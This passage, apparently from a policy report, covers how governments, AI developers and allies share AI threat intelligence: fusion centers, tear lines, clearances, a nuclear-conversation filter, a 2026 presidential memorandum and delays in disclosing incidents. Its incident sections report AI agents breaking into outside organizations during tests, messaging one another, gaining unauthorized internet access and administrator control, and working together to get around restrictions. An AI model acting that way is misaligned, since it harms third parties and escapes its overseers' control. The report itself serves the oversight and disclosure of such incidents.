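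This would be quicker than building a new center, since ODNI already has secure systems and access to the other agencies. But Clayton has two jobs, so the official in charge of the combined evidence would also help to oversee the companies. ODNI announced in August 2025 that it would cut its staff by more than 40% and fold in several specialist centers, including those for cyber threats and biosecurity. CAISI would struggle too on its present budget. Rosen and Covino want it to have at least $84 million a year, more than eight times what it has now.

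Egan and colleagues would instead make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks. Other agencies would keep their specialist knowledge, and a working group under the National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate policy and report to Congress. They also propose giving AI companies seats in the planned AI-ISAC and preparing a plan for compulsory sharing and testing in case the voluntary system fails. Companies might speak more freely to CAISI than to an intelligence agency. But CAISI would still depend on intelligence agencies for secret evidence, and those agencies could decide how much it saw.

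FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version of CAISI, called "CAISI+", responsible for testing models and coordinating the response to a crisis. This is more ambitious than naming CAISI as the lead and would require Congress and the administration to fund a much bigger organization.

Several existing bodies could also take on more without a new hub. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* suggests that CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative could share more intelligence about attacks on AI companies, and that the Frontier Model Forum could act as the companies' contact point for security agencies. CAISI or the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could receive sensitive reports and pass them on. This is the cheapest option, and agencies already work together. NIST, NSA and CISA, for example, jointly wrote the October guidance on AI incidents.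 But when a report goes to several agencies, each can assume another is responsible for it.

Britain has an advantage here because its National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, also works openly with companies. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) judged in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that Britain might be ahead of the United States in sensitive security testing of AI. They wanted a lead institution that could work inside AI companies while protecting their intellectual property, and they wanted allies involved from the start.

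### The records of earlier fusion centers

Hersman's model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress wrote into law in 2004. The 9/11 Commission had found that, before the 2001 attacks, agencies failed to pool what they knew. The center analyzes terrorism intelligence from across the government, but its director cannot direct operations.

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. His father had warned American officials in Nigeria the month before, and the NSA had intercepted discussions suggesting that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen planned to use a Nigerian in an attack. Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center had access to both the warning and the intercepts, but nobody connected them in time. The Senate Intelligence Committee identified 14 failures across several agencies and found that the center was not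 adequately organized for its job.

An AI center could fail in the same way even if companies sent it everything. Someone must have the job of following each lead until there is an answer, and the counterterrorism center later created a group to do this. One well-known failure does not show that the counterterrorism center has done more harm than good, since much of its successful work would be secret. But it is an imperfect model because it combines information the government already holds, while Hersman's center would also depend on companies that could stop cooperating.

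Domestic fusion centers are closer to her proposal in that respect. States and cities set them up after 2001, with federal grants, to combine tips from police, federal agencies and sometimes private companies. In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the findings of a two-year bipartisan inquiry into them. The inquiry examined 610 draft intelligence reports that federal officers at the centers had filed over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. The Department of Homeland Security had cancelled 188 of them, many because they contained nothing useful or might have violated rules protecting Americans' privacy. Of the 386 unclassified reports the department published, only 94 had any connection to terrorism.

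The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot. Some reports only repeated news stories or information that the FBI had already shared. The department could not say how much it had spent on the centers, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

The department called the inquiry outdated and misleading. The investigators had concentrated on reports to Washington, although the centers also help local police with ordinary crimes and emergencies. That local work is a fair reason not to call the centers useless, but it does not explain why so many of the reports were poor. An AI center could repeat the problem if managers judged it by how many tips it processed. They should instead count how many assessments led someone to close accounts, change a safeguard or investigate further, and how many only repeated an earlier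 report.

### Secrecy, company influence and mission creep

A fusion center could make too much information secret. Because officials can classify combinations of unclassified facts, companies might be unable to read conclusions drawn from their own evidence. CSET also warns that too much government secrecy about AI could cause mistrust and misunderstanding between countries. The center could limit this secrecy by finishing an unclassified assessment before analysts add classified information. In the invented case, the provider could then at least see the reasoning behind the 20% estimate.

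Companies could also gain too much influence. A member company might press analysts to play down a weakness in its own model or exaggerate one in a rival's, and it could profit from early access to intelligence. A government body can come to depend on industry support even if no companies are members. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and backing, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). OpenAI may only want better testing, but it would have leverage over a center that relied on it for staff and funding. Shared governance should therefore be limited to how the center handles data, and government analysts alone should decide what the evidence shows.

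The greatest danger is that officials gradually find other uses for the data. Many domestic fusion centers expanded their focus from terrorism to all crimes and emergencies. In 2009, Missouri's center circulated a report on militias that treated support for certain presidential candidates as a possible warning sign, and the state withdrew it after complaints. In 2012, new rules let the National Counterterrorism Center keep some data about Americans with no known link to terrorism for up to five years, instead of 180 days.

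Chatbot conversations would be even more tempting, because people reveal so much in them. Congress should write the firewall into law, since an administration could change a policy as easily as the 2012 rules changed the time limit. The law should list the permitted uses, require the center to delete records that match no threat, and give an outside inspector access to the classified side. The first test would probably come when the police wanted the center's help with a serious crime unrelated to weapons or AI.

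## Passing classified findings to companies and allies

The people best placed to act on a classified finding about an AI threat often work for a company or an allied government. American officials can pass on such findings in six main ways, from public advisories to joint work in secure facilities. The methods that reveal the most also exclude most of a company's staff, especially those who aren't US citizens. In 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, announced a partial solution. Anthropic had used the agency's expertise to build a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons, without seeing the underlying classified knowledge.

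### Why companies need government intelligence

An AI developer has to decide which attackers to worry about before it can design a test. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

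Both thresholds are reasonable, but Anthropic has no intelligence service to tell it whether such groups exist or what is holding them back. If the groups mostly fail because they can't get materials, a test of scientific knowledge will exaggerate the danger. If they fail because they lack one skill, an average score across many skills could hide it.

Experts can also disagree about what a test shows. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four. Anthropic plans to drop an automated test of whether models can design DNA that evades the screening of orders, because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work.

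Government scientists could settle some of these doubts using evidence that companies can't see. CSET recommended that CAISI and the national laboratories continue using classified data to test models for chemical and biological risks, building on a 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy departments. A company could learn how its model scored without seeing the classified questions.

### Six ways to pass on a finding

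In an invented case, an informant tells an American agency that a foreign military unit is buying chatbot accounts from a particular reseller to study electricity companies' control systems. The report is Top Secret because the unit could identify the informant from it. Officials could use any of these methods to warn the AI provider. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Method | Speed | Main cost | Who misses out | What recipients may do |
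|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public advisory | Days to weeks | Attackers can read it too | Nobody | Use and repeat it freely |
| Tear line | Hours to days | Loss of detail | Depends on the label | Search their records and share within the label's limits |
| Downgrading after a set time | Weeks to years | The warning may arrive too late | Anyone without the lower clearance, until the report is unclassified | Whatever the new level allows |
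| One-time briefing | Days | Officials' time and a secure room | Everyone not invited, usually including non-citizens | Act on it without revealing the secret |
| Cleared staff | Months to set up, then hours | Background checks and secure offices | Nearly all non-citizens | Read reports in a secure room and advise colleagues in general terms |
| Joint work in a secure facility | Months to set up | Classified computers and staff from both sides | Anyone without clearance and a need-to-know | Work with the secrets inside and take out only what officials have reviewed |

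Officials could issue a public advisory warning that state hackers are using resold accounts. The advisory would reach small and foreign developers as well as large American ones, but the hackers could also read it and change resellers. CSET pointed out that when intelligence is too sensitive to release, agencies can still share what they have learned from securing their own facilities.

A tear line divides a report into a detailed upper part for a few readers and a less detailed lower part that can be shared more widely. An analyst would put the name of the unit, the reseller and the source in the upper part. The lower part might contain a single sentence: "Hackers working for a foreign state are buying chatbot accounts from resellers to study electricity companies' control systems." The provider could then check its resold accounts for questions about those systems, but without the reseller's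 name it would have to examine more innocent customers. Writing the lower part at the same time as the rest of the report helps, because a later request for a version to share may have to go through several offices.

Downgrading means moving information to a lower classification level. Under the 2009 White House order, the official who classifies something must set a date or event that will end its classification. If the official can't determine an earlier one, the normal period is ten years, with a maximum of 25. That is far too slow when open-weight models may match today's best closed ones at hacking in about four months. Officials could instead lower the report to Secret after 30 days and release most of it once the provider had closed the accounts. Hersman considers downgrading on a timetable essential but doesn't suggest how long the periods should be.

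In a one-time briefing, officials invite a few people to a secure room, have them sign nondisclosure agreements and tell them about a single subject. Hersman recommends such briefings for the most sensitive topics. The 2009 order also lets an agency head share classified information with people who would not normally qualify if there is an imminent threat to life or the homeland needs defending. This emergency rule isn't limited to citizens, so it could cover a foreign engineer who was the only person able to fix a dangerous fault.

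Clearances work better for regular warnings. The government usually pays for the background investigation, and the company pays for secure offices and the people to run them. Officials also check whether foreign owners could influence the company. Hersman expects that clearing company staff will remain slow and that few will hold clearances. A rarely used exception gives non-citizens limited access, up to Secret, but many leading AI researchers still couldn't read the report about the reseller.

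In a secure facility, company engineers and intelligence analysts can work on the same evidence and ask each other questions. They could compare the provider's logs with the informant's account and find the reseller's customers together. This requires computers that can handle classified information, and even government agencies have been slow to modernize theirs. The NNSA only recently authorized its first cloud service for secret nuclear data, built with Amazon Web Services, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The agency intends the service for an Energy Department science program, not for joint work on threats.

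### The filter for nuclear conversations

After a year of testing Claude, the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let the company use it, so Anthropic's staff could train the filter to recognize the signs without learning the classified information that made them important.

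The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its customers' conversations, so neither could show the other its most useful test material. They used invented conversations instead. Anthropic started with examples from the NNSA and generated more than 300 harmful and harmless prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear*. The NNSA checked the filter's labels, Anthropic improved the filter, and they repeated the process.

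In preliminary tests, the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. It labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures also reveal roughly how many prompts were harmless. Since there were no false alarms, every mistake was a harmful prompt that the filter missed, so:

share of harmful prompts = overall error rate / miss rate = 3.8% / 5.2% ≈ 73%

If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. By the 3/n rule used earlier for safe test runs, a filter that flags none of 80 independent harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

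The filter raised some false alarms when Anthropic began using it on a percentage of real conversations. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged some people who were only discussing events. Anthropic then used another tool to summarize groups of flagged conversations, and the extra context showed that these people's conversations were harmless. The filter also caught the company's own testers, who had sent deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that it was running.

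That is a good sign, but Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rate for real conversations. The published test was also fairly easy, because its prompts came from the same NNSA guidance that shaped the filter. Someone who disguised their purpose might be harder to catch. The two organizations that built the filter also evaluated it.

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that the filter is needed. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear* summarizes her argument that a model is only as good as its training data, so the filter is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

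A model that contains no secrets might still be dangerous if it could combine public facts in a new way, which was the government's worry in the *Progressive* case. The filter could also help identify someone who wants a weapon even if Claude can't help them build it. But Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether the NNSA's testers ever got dangerous information out of Claude, so Khlaaf's objection is still a good reason not to treat the 94.8% figure as a measure of how much danger the filter prevents.

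Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA. The Forum's program on nuclear risks, described in *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, aims to develop a shared understanding of threats, tests and safeguards. The description doesn't show whether any other member has built a similar filter.

The method could work for other threats if officials can describe warning signs without revealing why those signs matter. This may be harder in biology, where vaccine researchers and weapon-makers can ask the same questions.

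### The memorandum of June 5, 2026

In Section 4(c) of *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Defense Department (which the memorandum calls the Department of War), the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The partnerships were meant to protect the most advanced American AI from threats, including rivals that train their own models on its answers.

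The partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, joint attempts to break AI systems, help with vetting staff, joint security research and better protection for data centers. None of these is compulsory, so an agency could comply by helping a company protect its data centers without sharing any intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* also describes the effort as voluntary for companies.

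The memorandum does not explain what help with vetting means. Officials might check whether a job applicant has links to a foreign intelligence service, which would help protect a model's weights. Such a check would not give the applicant clearance to read secrets. Under a separate provision, officials must start work on a reserve of AI experts from outside government who can help with national security problems. If the government cleared these experts in advance, it could brief them quickly in a crisis, but the memorandum doesn't commit it to doing so.

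Section 4(c) is also too narrow to clearly cover all the threats companies face. It covers the protection of AI technology, so an agency could use it to warn a developer about a plan to steal its model weights. A warning that a terrorist group wanted to use a chatbot to make a biological weapon would fit less easily. Hersman objected that the memorandum focused on cyber threats and treated partnerships as ad hoc arrangements. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret*, that lawmakers had also criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

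The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, isn't among the agencies responsible for the partnerships, although CAISI already tests the companies' models. Agencies need to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". The NSA could therefore warn a developer about a threat while CAISI, unaware of the warning, tested that developer's model.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the agencies met the October deadline, because the memorandum does not require them to publish the partnerships or name the companies. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by September 3, so part of the policy is secret. A company that received no intelligence could not sue, because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights.

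Section 3(b) of the memorandum could affect which companies receive warnings. It tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. But an agency may grant an exception for up to a year, including to share threat intelligence. The agency's head must report the exception to the White House within 30 days.

A dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026 showed why such an exception might be needed. After the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The review raised doubts about the nuclear partnership for reasons unrelated to nuclear risk. An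 exception would at least let an agency keep sending warnings to a company while disputing military contracts with it.

### Sharing with allies

CAISI and UK AISI can cooperate most easily when a company gives both of them the same evidence. Both institutes tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and Anthropic promised in the model's system card to give each of them a copy of its report on the model's capabilities with very little removed, so neither government needed the other's permission to read it. During a week of cyber tests, CAISI and its government partners also found new flaws in several pieces of software, which CAISI planned to report privately to the software's maintainers.

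Intelligence is harder to share because the agency that produced it can restrict where it goes. If the agency marks a report "originator controlled", recipients need its permission to pass it on. The same usually applies to secrets from a foreign government. In the earlier example of the suspected weapons program, the strongest evidence was a classified report from an ally. American officials would need the ally's consent to give the report to the AI provider, and the ally might refuse if it feared exposing a source.

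Some American reports carry the marking NOFORN, which bars release to any foreign national. Others allow release to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. That permission is for the five governments, so it doesn't by itself let a British engineer at a Californian company read the report. The EU AI Office is outside the group and would probably need an unclassified version or a separate agreement.

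Hersman suggests starting with links like the one between CAISI and UK AISI, then adding other Five Eyes partners if they can deal with export controls, which can apply even to unclassified findings. Sharing nuclear weapons data requires a special agreement, which the United States and Britain have had since 1958. Hersman warns that these two countries already know much more about these threats than most others do, and that limited foreign access to frontier models will widen the gap.

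The June memorandum tells the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize studying threatening foreign AI, and the State Department to plan how to share the results with allies. It sets no deadline for either. Allies may also want access to American models. They can't take that access for granted, because the US government blocked UK AISI from accessing Anthropic's latest models in June.

In September 2026, the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Its purpose is different, since neither country would want to reveal its intelligence sources to the other. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese company's network, American officials could use the channel to explain that the break-in was not deliberate. Chinese officials might not believe them, and a detailed explanation could reveal weaknesses in the American system. The announcement is not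 evidence that either government has used the channel to report an incident.

### Leaks, favored companies and staff who cannot explain

Every person who learns a secret adds to the risk of a leak, and AI companies are attractive targets for spies. A filter can also leak information, because someone could send it many slightly different questions and work out which subjects worry the government. A filter that silently flags conversations for review reveals less than one that refuses at once, but it may let a dangerous conversation continue. Hersman wants security checks to assess whether attackers could manipulate the filters and models, as well as whether staff are trustworthy.

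Classified warnings can also give some companies an advantage. A large developer with military contracts may already have cleared staff and secure offices, while a small one would have to get its staff cleared and build the offices. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each. If only companies like these learned about a new kind of attack, their customers would be safer, but the attackers might target smaller rivals instead. Officials could limit this by sending the same tear line to every affected developer at the same time, whether or not it had a government contract.

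The hardest problem may arise inside a company that has received a warning. An engineer with a security clearance might learn the reseller's name and tell her manager to close its customers' accounts. If the manager has no clearance, she can't tell him why. He could close the accounts on evidence he can't check, cutting off innocent customers, or ignore her advice and leave the hackers with access.

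Clearing a senior executive as well as an engineer would help, because someone with the authority to act could then hear the reasons. The company could also agree in advance that a cleared employee may order certain steps, such as slowing down suspicious accounts, for a few days without explaining them. But a permanent change to a model's safeguards needs agreement from more people, and engineers who don't know why it was made may weaken it by accident. Officials should therefore write a tear line for the people who will do the work, even after briefing the company's cleared staff.

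## How the channels worked in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into the computers of outside organizations during training or tests, without the developers intending it. In four well-documented cases, most of the delay came before the developer noticed anything, so faster sharing alone could not have removed it. But OpenAI knew for about four weeks that an agent had broken into an Australian government website before it told the government, and Google knew about its incidents for about seven weeks before it told the public.

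### Who knew what, and when

- **Hugging Face.** OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.
- **Medicare.** An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.
- **Anthropic's tests.** Claude models got into the real systems of three organizations during exercises that Anthropic had designed around fictional targets.
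- **Google's test.** A Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a similar exercise run by the security firm Irregular.

| Incident | Date of event | Days until the developer knew | Days until a government knew | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | 9 (July 20) | 5 or fewer, from Hugging Face; unknown from OpenAI | 5 (Hugging Face, July 16); 10 (OpenAI, July 21) |
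| Medicare | June 18 | About 55 (by August 12) | 84 (September 10) | 97 (September 23) |
| Anthropic's tests | From April; exact date unknown | 82–117 (between July 21 and 27) | Unknown | 91–120 (July 30) |
| Google's test | May; exact date unknown | About 60–90 (end of July) | Unknown | 110–140 (September 18) |

The counts start on the first day of each event, and the ranges cover every possible date in the month. The Medicare dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which used emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. The gap between the break-in and the email was 83 days when both are dated in a single time zone. The usual figure of 84 days combines an American date for the break-in with an Australian date for the email.

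The column on governments has the most gaps. Google said it had notified federal authorities but gave no date, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Anthropic does not appear to have published a date either. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, The National (2026) could not establish whether the company had told the White House or federal cyber agencies about the Hugging Face attack, and the FBI declined to comment.

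### Break-ins that nobody noticed

Anthropic said that it found its incidents by reviewing its past cyber tests, prompted by OpenAI's announcement on July 21 of similar incidents. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reported that the company suspended those tests on July 23 and contacted the affected organizations on July 27. PBS reported that two of the three told Anthropic they had not noticed the activity, and that the company was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic contacted the victims and told the public within about a week of finding the incidents. This evidence, which comes mostly from Anthropic itself, suggests that the incidents went unreported because they were undetected rather than because the company was reluctant to disclose them.

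Google's incidents also went unnoticed at first. Irregular left an internet connection open by mistake in May and told Google about the break-ins at the end of July, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Irregular was also involved in similar incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. If someone had spotted the problem during Anthropic's tests in April, a warning to Irregular's other customers might have prevented Google's incidents in May.

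In the Medicare case, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the break-in for weeks. OpenAI found it only when it searched billions of past training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

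Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar break-in at an Australian government website. The lawmakers could not check this without the company's records.

Sharing can still help other companies detect incidents, because they learn what to look for. By late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet when they should not have been able to. A warning to the other members of the Frontier Model Forum could have started Anthropic's search eight weeks earlier. It would have come too late to prevent the first of Anthropic's incidents, but the victims could have learned about them much sooner. Public accounts of the four cases do not show whether anyone used the Forum's agreement.

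### Warnings that OpenAI did not understand

OpenAI had at least three warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's own technical report:

- **Late May:** The internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and getting unauthorized internet access.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cyber test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
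- **July 5:** After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system as administrators. They shut the system down and canceled the agents' access to it, but OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. The leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The response was delayed mainly because the company did not recognize the importance of evidence it already had.

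No outside group has published a check of that part of the story. All three warnings came before July 7, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze only the events of July 7 to July 13 in the attack.

OpenAI promptly shared one part of its findings when it told the software company JFrog on July 6 about a flaw the agents had exploited in its software. Companies have reported software flaws to one another for decades. OpenAI had no equally familiar routine for warning other developers that its agents were working together to get around their restrictions, although that discovery was more unusual.

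Hugging Face detected the attack itself. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it knew an AI agent system was responsible but not whose system it was. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

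On July 20, the two companies connected the attack to OpenAI. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials while investigating a new alert and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own role when it learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

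If Hugging Face had that server name by July 16 and had sent it privately to the main AI developers, OpenAI might have recognized it up to four days sooner. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but OpenAI's agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on July 19. A center that received evidence from both companies, as Hersman and others have proposed, could also have made the match. There is no public sign that the report to law enforcement led to one.

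### Developers that knew and waited

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in by August 12, but the company did not tell the Australian government for another 29 days. It later said that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a second reason at the October hearing, saying that staff had seen the break-in as a technical matter and looked for technical people to contact (Dar, *OpenAI admits Australian govt website breach response 'not good enough'*, 2026).

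Both explanations may be true. The first suggests that OpenAI needed a deadline for sending preliminary findings, and the second that it needed a rule about whom to tell. Under either explanation, the 29-day delay happened because OpenAI knew about the break-in and did not disclose it. The released documents do not show that OpenAI intended to hide the break-in permanently. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email and said that Altman had not mentioned the break-in. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it at the time.

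While OpenAI waited, any other intruder who found the weakness in the portal could have used it. A short message naming the portal would have let the agency start checking. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

OpenAI acted faster the next time. In the week before the hearing, it alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks*. The 48 hours may have started when OpenAI discovered the hack, not when it happened.

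Google had known about its incidents since the end of July but chose not to make them public. It disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google said that disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognized a real company. It compared the episode to a "bug bounty", in which companies pay outside researchers for finding flaws. The comparison is weak because companies that offer bounties invite people to test their systems. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security firm Corridor, objected that models were exceeding their limits and carrying out real cyberattacks.

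Google told the three companies and federal authorities, so it may have delayed disclosure only to the public. But anyone comparing the AI laboratories before September would still have given Google too much credit. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few laboratories with no disclosed security lapse.

Reporting laws would have done little to speed up any of these disclosures. The American state laws mostly require a report only when there has been an injury or enormous damage, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of that attack.

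### The Medicare email inside the Australian government

OpenAI's email reached Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw it almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon, and began to verify the problem on Monday.

Services Australia confirmed the weakness on Tuesday, September 15, and reported it that day to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber agency, according to Information Age and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the weakness until nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not contact it for details until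 September 22.

OpenAI's wording may have contributed to the delay. Its email described a "security vulnerability", and the agency's security chief first told colleagues about a possible vulnerability. But the email also explained that an OpenAI model had already used the weakness to read files, which made it a report of a break-in. Services Australia has a security center that works around the clock, but OpenAI had not sent the email there. A published emergency contact for AI incidents could have saved more than a day, and a rule that such reports go to the AI Safety Institute at once could have let the institute know more than a week sooner.

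On November 10, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, but the government has not set the deadline, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government did not release the review's findings, so its conclusions about the delays inside government are not public.

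The police also did not receive the information in a form they could act on. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### The restriction on Mythos and Fable

On June 12, the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models. Access returned at the end of the month. This failure differed from those in the four break-ins, where people who needed evidence got it late or not at all. In June, the government had evidence and acted on it, but Anthropic disputed what it showed.

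A shared factual record, checked by both sides, might have narrowed the dispute. It would have listed the model version, the safeguards in place, the task, the number of attempts and the results, and noted whether older models could do the same thing and which points remained in dispute.

Suppose officials had seen a model complete a dangerous task in three of ten attempts with its safeguards off, while Anthropic's staff had seen no successes in ten attempts with the safeguards on. Both observations would be correct. If the test settings had been written down, the two sides could have stopped arguing about the results and discussed whether an attacker could remove the safeguards. They might then have agreed on a narrower restriction, or on a few days of further tests before any restriction took effect.

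A record would not have settled how much risk was acceptable. If the evidence came from a secret source, Anthropic would have needed cleared staff or a tear line to see any of it. The fact that access returned after less than three weeks does not prove the original evidence was wrong. Officials could have changed their minds for other reasons, such as new safeguards or pressure from allies.

The restriction also shut out UK AISI, which could have helped settle a dispute over a test by repeating it. An exception for allied government testers would have let it check the evidence without lifting the restriction on other users.

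### How outsiders could judge a sharing system

Four measures would show whether information about AI threats reaches people in time to be useful.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result from the four break-in cases | Can outsiders calculate it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Days from the event until the developer tells the government | 84 days for Medicare; unknown for the others | For one case in four |
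| First found by outsiders | Incidents first found outside the developer, divided by all known incidents | 1 in 4, or 2 in 4 if a testing contractor counts as an outsider | Yes, for published incidents |
| Feedback to reporters | Days from a report to the first useful reply | 12 days for Medicare; the same day between OpenAI and Hugging Face | Rarely |
| Warnings that led to action | Warnings followed by a protective step, divided by all warnings | Unknown; Anthropic suspended its tests two days after OpenAI's announcement | No, because most warnings are private |

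The time to notice is more useful in two parts:

time to notice = time to discover + time to tell

For Medicare, this gives 84 = 55 + 29. Better monitoring could shorten the first part, the time to notice, while a reporting deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the second, the time to report. The split also avoids punishing companies for searching their old records. OpenAI is reviewing tests as far back as November 2025. If it found a break-in from that month and reported it the next day, its average time to notice would rise sharply, even though it was right to search and had reported promptly.

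The share of incidents that outsiders find first has a similar problem, because nobody can count the incidents that remain undiscovered. A low share may mean that developers monitor their agents well, or that victims monitor their own systems badly. Public accounts show that Hugging Face noticed a break-in before a developer told it, but that Services Australia and two of the organizations in Anthropic's tests did not. They don't settle the question for the other victims. This is a tiny sample, but it suggests that victims cannot be relied on to catch what developers miss.

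Companies and agencies could also improve their scores without making anyone safer. A developer could send an instant notice that is too vague to use, and an agency could count every forwarded email as an action. A notice should count only if the recipient can act on it, and an action should count only if it protected someone, for example by fixing a flaw or stopping a test. The agency should also publish how many warnings were false, since it could otherwise score well by acting on every warning.

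Public databases supply only part of the information needed to assess how the channels worked. The AI Incident Database dates the Hugging Face attack to July 11 and links to 12 reports, so readers can calculate the time to publication. It does not record when OpenAI told a government. Outsiders would need figures from the agencies that receive reports to assess feedback and action, but neither CISA nor CAISI appears to publish them for AI incidents.

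Agencies could fill most of the gaps by publishing four dates for each incident: when it happened, when the developer discovered it, when the government learned of it, and when someone first took a protective step. These dates would reveal no technical secrets, and an agency could withhold them until the victim had repaired its systems.

Governments should publish the same dates for their own tests, because those tests can also produce incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), UK AISI reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of UK AISI's cyber tests. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.
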